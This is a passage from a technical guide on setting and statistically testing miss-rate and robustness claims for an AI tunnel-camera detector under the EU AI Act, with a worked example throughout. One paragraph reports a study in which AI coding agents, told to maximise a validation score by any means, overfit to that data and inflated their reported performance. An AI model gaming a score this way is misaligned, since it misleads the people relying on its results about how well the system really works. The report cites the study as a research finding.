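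The company also needs to justify its confidence level. At 95% confidence, the system passes only if the upper confidence bound on its miss rate is 2% or lower. A sample with exactly 2% misses therefore fails, and the number of vehicles the company needs depends on how far the true rate is below 2%. If the true rate were above 2%, this test would wrongly pass the system at most 5% of the time. Drivers bear the consequences of a wrong pass, so the case for a higher confidence level is stronger when the harm is worse. The company also uses 95% for the wet-lens limit.

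### Fixing the claim before the test

Article 9(8) requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. The Act does not define "probabilistic thresholds", but the natural reading is a limit on how often the system may fail, such as the 2% limit, rather than a general standard such as "good performance". The Act also does not state how far in advance the provider must define the metrics and thresholds, but the requirement would have little point if the provider could do so after seeing the results. A company that measured a failure rate of 2.6% could then set its limit at 3%.

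Draft prEN 18228 defines a test plan as a written document in the provider's risk management file, which is a sensible place for the claim. Besides the limits, the company should record:

- the software version and alarm settings
- the operating domain, and the severity of each perturbation
- the definition of a miss
- the method for computing the confidence bound
- the rules for discarding unusable footage

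The software version matters because testing a model's robustness is different from improving it. Freiesleben and Grote describe an audit as a test of a fixed model. If the detector fails and the company retrains it on wet-lens footage, the retrained detector is a new model, and the old test results no longer apply. The company may also revise the claim after a failure, but it then has to justify the new limit in terms of the harm and test again on fresh data.

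### Two badly written claims

The claim "The system detects stopped vehicles with 99.8% accuracy" would not let an assessor conclude that the system detects any stopped vehicles. If one video clip in 500 from a tunnel shows a stopped vehicle, a system that never raises an alarm is right 99.8% of the time. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues discuss a skin cancer app advertised with the same figure. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that an app that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well.

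The statement "In poor visibility, the system still detected 95% of stopped vehicles" uses a better measure, and its figure matches the 5% miss rate that the company's claim allows for a wet lens. But "poor visibility" could mean smoke, a failed lamp or a few drops of water, so the assessor could not tell which hazard the company had tested or how severe it was. Without the result for clear conditions, the assessor could not work out how much performance the system had lost. The 95% might also be 19 vehicles out of 20, which is compatible with a true miss rate above 20%. Nothing shows that the company chose 95% as its limit before it saw the result.

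### When providers set their own bar

A well-written claim can still be too lenient. The tunnel company chose every figure in its derivation, and it profits from a lenient limit. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) acknowledges that commercial providers have an interest in resolving uncertainties in ways that lower their costs.

They nevertheless want providers to weigh costs and benefits openly, citing what happened with medical devices. In 2010, the Commission objected to a standard that let manufacturers consider cost when deciding how far to reduce a risk. The standard's publisher later clarified that manufacturers in Europe could not take economic considerations into account in that decision. Some consultants then advised their clients to put the cost analysis in a separate document. This doesn't show how many manufacturers did so, but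 where they did, an assessor would see the threshold without the reasoning behind it.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino would limit self-interest by giving safety more weight than cost. They favour ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), under which a provider may omit a precaution only if its burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Under ALARP, the tunnel company could not refuse to fit a cheap lens heater just because its detector already met the 3-point limit.

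They also support giving outsiders a say. They were writing about the draft Act, and the final Article 9 adopted only some of the wording they preferred. It requires providers to reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible", but omits the European Parliament's proposal to involve experts and outside stakeholders where relevant. The company's talks with tunnel operators are therefore good practice that Article 9 does not require.

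Comparison with existing practice gives a provider less freedom. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest it as a natural starting point when an AI system replaces an existing procedure. If a tunnel's old road sensors miss 1% of stopped vehicles, replacing them with cameras that miss 2% makes the tunnel more dangerous, even if the company derived its limit carefully. If the cameras only supplement the sensors, a 2% miss rate may be acceptable. The method is less useful for a new kind of system, which has no existing procedure to compare with, and it leaves open whether to compare with an average human operator or the best one.

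Levy and Perl would have a competent authority, rather than the provider, publicly set the acceptable failure probability and the range of perturbations before anyone tests the system. They compare this to a speed limit, through which society accepts some accidents in return for mobility. Their scheme is the most direct answer to the objection, but it doesn't fit the Act's current procedure for tunnel systems, which involves no authority before sale. The Commission could set these figures through common specifications, but it would face the same uncertainty about collisions as the company.

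Until an outside body sets a figure, the written derivation is the most useful check on the company. The company can still choose a lenient figure, but the derivation gives a market surveillance authority specific assumptions to dispute, such as one serious collision for every 100 missed vehicles.

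## Measuring failure rates on held-out data

The tunnel company claims that its detector misses at most 2% of stopped vehicles in the declared conditions. The most direct test is to run the finished system on footage the developers never used and count the misses. Suppose the company has such footage of 400 stopped vehicles and the detector misses 3, a miss rate of 0.75%, which is well under the limit. Whether the claim passes depends on how much higher the true rate could be and on how the company obtained the footage of those 400 vehicles.

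### What the test estimates

A held-out test estimates the failure rate on inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, illustrates this with an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its accuracy is correctly measured as 94% on a test set of 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures, and as 86% on a set with those numbers reversed. In Germany, where Wiesbrock puts the ratio of dogs to cats at three to four, the classifier would be right 90.7% of the time.

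The same thing can happen with the tunnel detector that misses 20% of motorcycles and 1% of other vehicles. Its overall miss rate is 1.95% when motorcycles make up 5% of stops, but it would be about 1.2% on a test set with 1% motorcycles and 2.9% on one with 10%.

The company should therefore draw its test events at random from all the stops in the operating domain. If it can't, it can estimate how common each kind of stop is and weight the results accordingly. Wiesbrock suggests dividing the domain into classes until the failure rate is roughly even within each one. Wiesbrock admits that this can hardly be done systematically for a complex domain. Even so, a rough model of the frequencies is better than none.

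*BMD-45* (Sharma, Mhatre et al., 2026) presents a collection of images from traffic cameras in Bengaluru. Its test set contains the 5,110 hardest of the 10,000 images with the most annotators. Choosing hard images helps to separate good detectors from mediocre ones, but a miss rate measured on them would probably be higher than the rate in ordinary use.

### Calculating the upper bound

The standard calculation treats each stopped vehicle as a trial that ends in a detection or a miss. It assumes that the trials are independent and that the probability of a miss is the same in each. The exact method, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, finds the miss rate at which a result at least this good would have only a 5% chance of occurring. For k misses in n events, the upper bound u is the solution of

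Σ C(n, i) × u^i × (1 − u)^(n − i) = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to i = k

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i events out of n. With no misses, only the term (1 − u)^n remains, so

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The table gives the smallest test that supports the company's 2% limit at 95% confidence.

| Misses | Independent events needed |
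|---|---|
| 0 | 149 |
| 1 | 236 |
| 2 | 313 |
| 3 | 386 |
| 4 | 456 |

With 3 misses in 400 events, the upper bound is about 1.9% and the claim passes. With 4 misses, it is about 2.3% and the claim fails, even though the observed rate of 1% is half the limit. To support a stricter limit of 0.1%, the company would need far more data: 2,995 events with no misses. The company assumed 200 stops a year per tunnel when it derived its limit, and at that rate, collecting that many events from one tunnel would take about 15 years.

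Whether a system passes can depend on how the bound is calculated. A common shortcut assumes that the error in the measured rate follows a bell curve. With 4 misses in 400, it gives a bound of about 1.8%, and the system passes. *CORE-RL* (2026), a framework for certifying software that learns by trial and error, rejects this shortcut because its intervals are too narrow when failure rates are near zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against it for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points, but notes that the exact method often gives wider intervals than necessary. The exact method also has a two-sided version, which splits the 5% between an upper and a lower limit. With 3 misses, its upper limit would be about 2.2%, and the system would fail. The test plan should therefore record the exact one-sided bound as the method.

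A good detector can easily fail this test. One with a true miss rate of 1% would pass a 400-event test only 43% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.5% would pass 86% of the time. *Available Guardrails* (2026), a paper on certifying machine-learning systems, points out that the sample needed for a high chance of passing can grow rapidly. The company should use its development results to choose a sample size that gives a good detector a fair chance of passing.

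The company must also keep to that sample size. Suppose it sees 4 misses in 400 stops, films another 56 without a miss and reports 4 in 456, which passes according to the table. The company would have stopped at 400 if the result had been better, so it has had two chances to pass and the 5% error rate no longer holds.

### Events from the same camera

The calculation so far treats the 400 events as independent. Suppose instead that they come from 20 cameras, with 20 events each. A badly aimed camera may miss several vehicles for the same reason, so its twentieth event adds less information than its first. Survey statisticians express this loss as a design effect. If the correlation between two outcomes from the same camera is 0.1, the design effect is

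1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9

The 400 events then provide about as much information as 400 ÷ 2.9 = 138 independent ones. At the same observed miss rate of 0.75%, the upper bound rises to about 3.4%, so the data no longer support the claim.

More footage from the same cameras would not be enough. With a correlation of 0.1, 20 cameras can provide at most as much evidence as 20 ÷ 0.1 = 200 independent events, which would still leave the bound at about 2.7%. At the same miss rate, four events from each of 200 cameras would give a bound of about 1.6%, which is low enough.

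The company can't estimate the correlation well from three misses. It could instead use a measure that varies from event to event, such as the time until the alarm, or misses from earlier development tests. If it has neither, taking one event per camera is the safest choice, though cameras in the same tunnel may still share bad lighting or a software setting.

Ignoring dependence can make a confidence interval badly wrong, as Roth found for cross-validation in *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026). Developers using cross-validation split the data into parts, often five, and test each part with a model trained on the rest. The results are not independent because the models share most of their training data. Roth calculated the usual 95% intervals for three types of model on 1,833 datasets and checked them against a separate half of each dataset. Only 55% of the intervals contained the result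 from that half. Chance error in the comparison half explains some of the shortfall, but an assessor should not accept such an interval as a confidence bound.

### Several conditions at once

The company may want a separate bound for each of ten conditions, such as bends, entrances and heavy traffic. With 149 clean events in each, every bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten bounds is too low can reach 40%.

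The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of conditions. For joint confidence of 95%, each of the ten bounds may be wrong only 0.5% of the time, which requires 263 clean events per condition, or 2,630 in all. The number needed per condition grows only with the logarithm of the number of conditions, so doubling to 20 conditions raises it only to 297.

The company doesn't need the correction if it decided beforehand that the system passes only when all ten conditions pass. In that case, 149 events without a miss in each condition are enough, because a condition with a miss rate above 2% has at most a 5% chance of passing its own test. The company does need the correction if it publishes all ten bounds as jointly reliable, or if it keeps the conditions that passed and removes the others from the operating domain.

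### Leakage from the training data

The bound means little if information from the test data has leaked into the training. Such leakage happens easily with fixed cameras. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), a study of wildlife cameras, warns against splitting images at random, because one passing animal triggers a burst of nearly identical frames and the background stays the same for months. A tunnel camera records the same kind of footage when a lorry stops.

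In *A geometric and deep learning reproducible pipeline for monitoring floating anthropogenic debris*, Grimmer, Wenger and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on 6,013 images from two riverbank cameras. They first divided the images at random into training, validation and test sets. They then grouped the images into 53 scenes, kept each scene within a single set, and trained again. The larger of the two retrained models missed 47.1% of objects, up from 6.3% with the random split. Leakage between the training and test sets may not account for the whole difference, since the second test set contained different scenes, perhaps harder ones, and all the debris images came from a single day. Even so, a company that split its footage at random could report a miss rate several times too low.

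Leakage is also common in established test collections. Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026), in *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, examined the 128 datasets of a standard archive for classifying time series, such as heart recordings and sensor readings. In 41 of them, the test data were not independent of the training data. Seventeen contained exact copies, and in one of these the copies made up 37% of the test set. For 65 datasets, the records were too incomplete to establish whether the two sets shared a source. An assessor who receives tunnel clips without camera names and recording times cannot establish this either.

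Some kinds of leakage matter much more than others. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, ran 600 paired comparisons on tabular data, each with and without one of five kinds of leakage. The comparisons used AUC, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, from 50 points for guessing to 100 for perfect ranking. Adding copies of a fifth of the test cases to the training data raised AUC by 1.52 points on average. The increase was 2.55 points for random forests, which can memorise individual cases, and 0.65 for a simpler model. Using the test data only to put the inputs on a common scale made almost no difference. Roth found much the same pattern, but neither study tested video, where near-copies are easier to overlook. An assessor with limited time should still check for shared footage before checking scaling.

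The remedy is to split the data by source before training. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give the example of skin images, where it can be better to keep all of a patient's images on the same side of the split, because the system will be used on new patients. The tunnel company sells to new tunnels, so it should hold out whole tunnels. If it holds out only individual cameras, the test may show how well the detector works at another spot in a tunnel that was in the training data.

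An assessor can also search for near-copies after the split. The wildlife study found none, but 16–18% of its validation and test images still shared a camera view with a training image. Such a search can reveal a bad split, but a search that finds none doesn't show that the test covers new places.

### Using the test set more than once

Leakage can also happen through the developers' decisions. If the company adjusts the detector after it fails and tests it on the same 400 events again, each round favours changes that happen to suit those events.

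*Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for applied researchers, describes a constructed case with 50 candidate models, all about 86% accurate. The best score on a shared test set of 200 cases is 92.0%. When the developers choose the model without that set and test it once on 200 untouched cases, the score is 86.0%.

Real experiments often show a smaller effect. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 image and language models and compared choosing their settings on the test set with choosing them on separate validation data. Choosing on the test set inflated the scores on all five benchmarks, but usually by less than the random variation between data splits, and it barely changed the ranking of the models. This is reassuring for a researcher who wants to know which model is better, but the tunnel company has to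 show that one system stays below a fixed limit, and a ranking can't show that. In a test of 400 events, each miss changes the observed rate by 0.25 percentage points, and one more miss can turn a pass into a fail.

The effect also depends on how aggressively developers optimise the score. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had AI agents develop models while repeatedly checking them against a validation set. Under neutral instructions, the agents' gains mostly carried over to new data. When the researchers gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means, 38 of 102 recorded models scored over 10% better on the validation set than on data the agents had never seen. A company that tells coding agents to get its detector's failure rate below 2% should therefore make sure they cannot access the test footage.

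Bertran and colleagues also tried a partial remedy, in which the agents learned only whether each new model beat the previous best. They did as well as they had with full scores. With 5,000 test cases and up to 50 attempts, the method has a mathematically guaranteed margin of error of 2.4 to 4.7 percentage points. A refinement can at best roughly halve this. Even then, the margin is too wide for a limit of 2%.

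The tunnel company can develop its detector on one set of footage and test it once on another. If the detector fails, testing the next version on new footage avoids leakage, but repeated attempts still raise the chance of passing by luck. A detector with a true miss rate of 2% has about a 4% chance of passing a 400-event test. If the company tested ten such versions, each on new events, there would be about a 34% chance that at least one passed. The file should therefore list every attempt, including the failures.

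### Wrong and missing labels

Someone has to decide which vehicles in the footage had stopped. The most dangerous mistake is to overlook a vehicle that the detector also missed, because that miss is then not counted. If the company overlooked one such vehicle among its 400 events, the true result would be 4 misses and the claim would fail.

Unlabelled objects are a common fault in test data for object detectors. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) compares the original labels of several image collections with new ones. Unlabelled objects were by far the most frequent error. COCO, a widely used collection of everyday photographs, had 16,219 of them, or 2,685 under a stricter definition.

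The company needs to find its test events through a source independent of the system, such as road sensors, breakdown records or people who watch whole stretches of video without seeing the alarms. If it searches its own alarm logs for stopped vehicles, it will find mainly those the system detected, so it will underestimate the miss rate.

If a test set is built from clips that earlier versions got wrong, some of those apparent failures will be labelling mistakes. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) estimates that test sets derived from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, have label error rates 1.7 to 5.8 times higher than ImageNet itself. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) finds that selecting images on which models fail raises the share of wrong labels.

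Correcting the labels can also introduce bias. The company has more reason to re-examine its 3 misses, where it may find that one of the vehicles was still rolling, than its 397 successes. The people who check the labels should review both without knowing which are which.

### Averages that hide weak groups

If motorcycles make up 5% of stops, a random sample of 400 contains about 20 motorcycles. If all 3 misses were motorcycles, the system would still meet the overall limit while missing 15% of motorcycles, and the upper bound on their miss rate would be about 34%. With no misses among the 20, that bound would still be 13.9%.

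To support a separate 2% limit for motorcycles, the company needs at least 149 motorcycle stops without a miss. A random sample would need almost 3,000 stops to include that many. Searching for motorcycle stops and testing them separately takes less work. If the company then includes them in the overall miss rate, it must weight them down to their real share of stops, and the simple formula for the bound no longer applies to the total.

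This approach becomes impractical as the number of groups grows. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that keeping several characteristics in proportion at once requires either a very large dataset or a compromise. Developers often compromise by matching each characteristic separately, which can leave combinations poorly represented. A tunnel test could have the right share of motorcycles and the right share of stops near the entrance, but hardly any motorcycles stopping near the entrance. The choice of which combinations get their own sample should be based on the risk analysis.

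### What a passed test leaves open

If the company draws its events properly and uses them once, a pass is strong evidence that this version of the detector misses at most 2% of stopped vehicles in conditions like those sampled. That result supports the accuracy the company declares under Article 15(3), but it supports robustness only for disturbances common enough to appear in the footage. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that standards could require a statement of which functions the tests cover and which interactions remain untested, with a schedule for covering more of them.

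Even a large random sample may contain no examples of a rare event. Suppose that one stop in 1,000 involves a burning vehicle, and that the detector misses every one because of the smoke. A sample of 400 stops has a 67% chance of containing no fires. The fires would add only 0.1 percentage points to the overall miss rate, although they are the cases where a missed alarm could kill the most people. The company can't wait for enough real fires to test the detector, so it has to stage or simulate them.

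This method cannot measure robustness to deliberate attacks at any sample size, because the bound applies only to vehicles that stop in normal traffic. A printed pattern on the back of a van might make the detector fail every time and still never appear in 2,995 ordinary stops.

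## Testing under changed conditions

With a clean lens, the tunnel company's detector missed 3 of 400 stopped vehicles, which meets the 2% limit. The company must still show that a wet lens raises the miss rate by at most 3 percentage points. A random sample of ordinary footage contains too few wet-lens cases to show this, so the company has to seek out or create wet-lens conditions.

Such a test is about distribution shift, a difference between the data that developers used to build or test a system and the data it meets in use. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call a shift natural if the test images are unmodified, and synthetic if someone has altered existing images to test robustness. For example, footage from a tunnel that the developers never filmed is a natural shift, while clean footage with water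 drops drawn onto it is a synthetic one. Natural footage is realistic, but a new tunnel differs from the old ones in many ways, so it is hard to tell why the miss rate is higher there. Altered footage is easy to make and isolates a single cause, but drawn water may not affect the detector as real water does.

### The same conditions in a different mix

Data can shift even when nothing new appears in it. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) treats data as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals or regions, whose shares can change between training and use. A change in how often water or smoke appears can change the detector's overall miss rate, just as a change in the share of motorcycles does.

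Suppose the company also promises its customers that the system will miss at most 2% of stopped vehicles across all conditions. The table shows hypothetical true miss rates for three conditions and how often each condition occurs in two tunnels.

| Condition | Miss rate | Share of stops, tunnel A | Share of stops, tunnel B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air, clean lens | 0.5% | 90% | 60% |
| Wet lens | 4% | 8% | 30% |
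| Smoke | 9% | 2% | 10% |
| All conditions | | 0.95% missed | 2.4% missed |

The software and its miss rate in each condition are the same in both tunnels. The promise is broken in tunnel B only because the mix of conditions changed. The overall miss rate there is also just below the 2.5% limit that the company derived from the risk of collisions.

These differences between groups can be much larger in practice. In one of the WILDS datasets, a model had to recognise land use in satellite images. It was right for 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa.

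The simplest remedy is to report a miss rate for each condition, so that a buyer can calculate the overall miss rate for its own tunnel. If those rates hold, the overall rate cannot exceed that of the worst condition, here 9%, whatever the mix of conditions.

*Available Guardrails* shows how far a provider can correct for a new mix of inputs in systems that answer only when they are confident enough. One such system sorts requests to an assistant. When 30% of the requests were outside its scope, only 75.3% of the answers it gave were correct. Adjusting the system to the exact new mix raised this to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. *Available Guardrails* also covers a harder case, in which the inputs look the same but the correct answers change. The tunnel detector would face this if an operator turned a traffic lane into an emergency bay. Reweighting old footage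 cannot correct for this change, because the footage does not reflect the new rule.

### New data from familiar sources

Data can shift even when researchers carefully try to collect the same kind again. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test set with 10,000 photographs from the original source, following the original labelling procedure. The models they tested lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy, and the best one fell from 83% to 72%. With a test set of this size, chance could explain only about one point of the drop.

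The ranking of the models barely changed. The newer models lost slightly less accuracy than the older ones, whereas they should have lost the most if developers had tuned them to the old test set. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably a little harder.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to the use of selection frequency, the share of annotators who judge that an image fits its label, to match the two sets. Measurements of this frequency are noisy, so images from a poorer pool of candidates that reach a given frequency are on average harder than that frequency indicates. After Engstrom and colleagues remeasured the frequencies and corrected for this bias, only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained. If the tunnel company films a second tunnel and finds twice as many misses,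 it should therefore check how its staff chose the clips before attributing the increase to the tunnel.

WILDS, a collection of ten datasets with natural shifts, includes only shifts that clearly reduced performance. Koh and colleagues left out several that did not, such as a change of location in an object recognition task for driving. The collection therefore shows that natural shifts can seriously reduce performance, but not how often they do.

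When a company sells a detector for use in new tunnels, the number of test tunnels matters as much as the number of clips. Suppose the detector stays within its limit in all five tunnels of a random sample. At 95% confidence, it could still exceed the limit in as many as 45% of tunnels (1 − 0.05^(1/5)).

### Altered copies at several strengths

Synthetic tests became common after Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and image compression, to ImageNet photographs at five severities each. For each kind of corruption c, a model's score is

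CE_c = (sum of its error rates over the five severities) ÷ (the same sum for AlexNet)

The baseline is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the overall score is the average of the 15 ratios. ResNet-50, a later network, scored 76.7%, so its error rates under corruption were roughly three quarters of AlexNet's. On a second version of the score, which first subtracts each model's error rate on clean images, ResNet-50 made almost no progress over AlexNet. Its improvement on corrupted images came mainly from being more accurate in general.

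Scores like these help researchers compare models. They are of little use for deciding whether a system passes, because they depend on the baseline and give every corruption equal weight, however rarely it occurs in use.

Averaging results over severities also hides information. *CNS-Bench* (2025) shows that models can rank differently at different severities of one ImageNet-C corruption, changed contrast. A stronger corruption also does not always do more harm. Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper (2026), in *Failure or Drift?*, tested software that works out a camera's path from its video. Under simulated rain, one program's error fell from 111.9 metres at the lowest severity to 87.9 metres at the highest. The tunnel company should therefore test the detector with less of the lens wet, such as 5% and 10% of the glass, as well as with 20%, and require it to pass at every level.

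### The draft international standard

ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 (ISO/IEC, 2025), a draft standard on statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, describes how to run such tests. The draft is dated 8 December 2025. BSI issued it for public comment on 2 February 2026 (*BS ISO/IEC 24029-3*, 2026), and a Serbian catalogue entry gives 28 April 2026 as the close of voting. The ISO/IEC catalogue lists it as under development and StandICT.eu's *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3* lists it as a draft, so it does not appear to have been published, and its details may change. Publication alone would not bring a presumption of conformity under the Act.

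Three of the draft's methods can support a pass or fail decision:

- **Performance drop.** The provider measures performance in expected and in unexpected conditions and subtracts one from the other.
- **Failure rate per test.** The provider applies a defined change to many inputs and counts how often the system responds wrongly.
- **Probability of violation.** The provider estimates how likely a random perturbation is to make the system fail.

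The provider must set a threshold for each method in advance and justify it, which fits the Act's requirement for "prior defined" thresholds. The draft also requires providers to test perturbations separately where possible, and then in meaningful combinations, such as a wet lens and a failed lamp. It recommends retesting robustness when the model moves to different hardware. This matters for the tunnel company if it develops its detector on a large computer and ships it on a small chip that calculates less precisely.

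Other metrics in the draft include an estimate of the smallest input change that could alter the model's decision and a measure of how sharply the model's output space curves. ISO/IEC says providers should use them "to compare robustness of different models and not in isolation". The tunnel company could use such a metric to choose between two candidate detectors, but a good value would not show that either one meets the 3-point limit. The draft also suggests that confident outputs indicate robustness, but without a similar warning. It needs one because a detector can be confident that a smoke-filled lane is empty and be wrong.

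The draft distinguishes three kinds of dataset.

| Dataset | Content | Tunnel example |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Ordinary data, often altered automatically during the test | Clean-lens clips |
| Instance-level contrastive | Pairs that differ only in the tested condition | Each clip with and without water drops |
| Set-level contrastive | Separate normal and abnormal sets, possibly of different size and origin | Clips from dry cameras and clips from wet ones |

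Before this draft appeared, Tamponi and colleagues doubted that another part in the series could be specific enough for such different uses of AI. They also pointed out that it covers only neural networks. The draft largely supports their doubt, because it leaves providers to choose the threshold according to the task, the domain and good practice, and gives no threshold for any task.

### The measured drop and its margin of error

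The tunnel company uses pairs. It adds simulated water drops to its 400 held-out clips and runs the same version of the detector on both copies of each clip. At 20% coverage, the results are:

| | Detected with a wet lens | Missed with a wet lens |
|---|---|---|
| **Detected with a clean lens** | 388 | 9 |
| **Missed with a clean lens** | 1 | 2 |

The detector misses 3 vehicles with a clean lens and 11 with a wet one. Only the ten pairs with different results affect the drop in detection rate. In nine of them the detector misses the vehicle only with the wet lens, and in one only with the clean lens, so the drop is (9 − 1) ÷ 400, or 2.0 percentage points. Results can differ in both directions because a small change to the image can make a borderline vehicle easier or harder to detect.

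Under the draft's decision rule, the provider shall consider the system robust "if the measured performance drop is lower than that threshold". The company's threshold is 3 points, so the detector passes. But the company claimed 95% confidence, and for that it needs the upper confidence bound on the drop:

standard error = √(9 + 1 − (9 − 1)² ÷ 400) ÷ 400 = 0.78 points

upper bound = 2.0 + 1.645 × 0.78 = 3.3 points

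The bound is above 3 points, so the detector fails. It also fails with a score interval, which is more reliable for small counts than the normal approximation used here and gives about 3.6 points. If several clips came from the same camera, the margin of error would be even wider.

The draft's rule is too lenient for a safety claim. If the wet lens really lowered the detection rate by 3 points, a test with 400 pairs would show a smaller drop nearly half the time. Even a detector with a true drop of 4 points would pass about one time in seven. The draft also sets no minimum sample size, so a provider could apply the rule to 20 clips. A provider that follows the draft can fix this by requiring in its test plan that the upper bound on the drop, not just the measured drop, stay below the threshold.

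The failed test doesn't show that the detector is too sensitive to water, because the sample is too small to establish that. The true drop may well be 2 points. If the proportions stayed the same, the company would need about 670 pairs to pass by the simple formula and about 890 by the score interval. As before, it has to fix the number of pairs in advance and use new clips.

Pairing the clips helps only a little here. Two separate sets of 400 clips with the same miss rates would have given an upper bound of about 3.5 points by the simple formula. Pairing helps more when most of the vehicles missed with a clean lens are also missed with a wet one. It also ensures that the wet clips don't happen to contain more motorcycles than the clean ones.

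### Tests that need no labels

The company can also use metamorphic tests to check the detector on unlabelled footage. A metamorphic test changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then checks for that effect. If the company mirrors a clip, the alarm should move to the mirrored position. If it adds a few drops of water, the alarm should stay the same. In ISO/IEC's examples from language, swapping neighbouring letters in a text should not change how a system classifies it, and adding a positive phrase should not make a sentiment classifier much less confident that the text is positive.

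Hendrycks and Dietterich built a similar test for images. Their ImageNet-P consists of short sequences in which a photograph gradually tilts, brightens or blurs, and the measure is how often the model's answer changes:

flip probability = changed answers ÷ pairs of neighbouring frames

For random noise, which does not build up over time, they compare each altered frame with the original.

In the wet-lens test, the result changed in 10 of 400 clips, a failure rate of 2.5%. The company could have counted these changes without knowing which clips contained stopped vehicles. But counting changes would not have revealed the two vehicles that the detector missed both times, and a detector that never raised an alarm would have a failure rate of zero.

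Metamorphic tests are therefore a poor basis for a claim about missed vehicles but a good way to search for weaknesses. The company could run months of footage from many tunnels through the detector, with and without added water, and have people examine only the clips where the alarm changed. The footage should include plenty of clips in which the detector raised an alarm, because most tunnel footage shows an empty lane or moving traffic, and a stable output there reveals little about misses.

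### Whether synthetic corruptions predict real ones

The company's result so far applies to simulated water. It is evidence about real water only if the simulation affects the detector in much the same way as real water does, and research findings on this are mixed.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions and found that robustness to synthetic shifts gave little or no robustness to natural ones. They measured effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on shifted data minus the accuracy expected of an ordinary model with the same accuracy on standard data. The adjustment is needed because models that are more accurate on standard data tend to be more accurate on shifted data too. In their example, a model that falls from 80% to 75% is more robust than one that falls from 90% to 76%, even though the second is still slightly more accurate. Training on larger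 and more varied data was the main way to improve robustness to natural shifts, but it didn't always help.

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They studied models that label every pixel of a street scene, and compared performance on 15 synthetic corruptions with performance on real images taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. Across models, the correlation between the two averages was 0.759, where 1 would be a perfect match. Results for single conditions varied widely:

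| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did, so a corruption's name doesn't reliably indicate which real condition it represents. The high average correlation is also weaker evidence than it appears. Agnihotri and colleagues correlated raw performance, so part of the agreement may come from good models doing well on both synthetic and real data. That could explain much of the disagreement with Taori and colleagues.

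Two studies from 2026 found that a model that beats another in a synthetic test can lose to it in real conditions. *GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on multiple-choice questions about videos. All of them were less accurate on corrupted videos, by 7.8 to 11.4 percentage points. Gemma 4-31B beat Cosmos-Reason2-32B by 3.4 to 7.0 points in simulated rain, snow, night and fog, but trailed it by 5.2 to 7.4 points in the real conditions. The real videos also showed different scenes and came with different questions, so the quality of the simulation may not be the only cause of the reversal.

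Thomas and colleagues compared two programs that track a camera's position. One program mostly did better under simple image changes, such as altered brightness. The other did better in all 33 comparisons using simulations that accounted for the scene's depth, so that fog thickened with distance. The more elaborate simulations correctly predicted which program would do better in real rain and winter conditions, but not on a real evening, and none predicted the size of the real error. With only one real recording per condition, the study provides weak evidence about any particular kind of weather, but it clearly shows the risk of choosing a simulation for convenience.

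Making artificial test images look more realistic is useful, but it does not show that test results will hold in real conditions. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for software that counts people in crowds, adjusts its artificial rain and snow until selected image statistics fall within the range of real weather photographs. The paper acknowledges that this checks appearance, not whether the same models do well in real weather.

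None of these studies compares a simulated wet lens with a real one. GRAPE-Bench includes a synthetic wet lens, but its real videos cover only weather and darkness, so the tunnel company has to make the comparison itself. It could mount two cameras side by side in a closed tunnel, spray one lens, stage several stops, then swap the wet and dry cameras to cancel out differences between them. If real water raised the miss rate by 6 percentage points and simulated water raised it by 2, the company would have to improve the simulation or rely on staged tests alone.

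Until it has done this, a failed synthetic test is more informative than a passed one, because a failure reveals a weakness worth investigating, while a pass may only show that the simulation is too easy.

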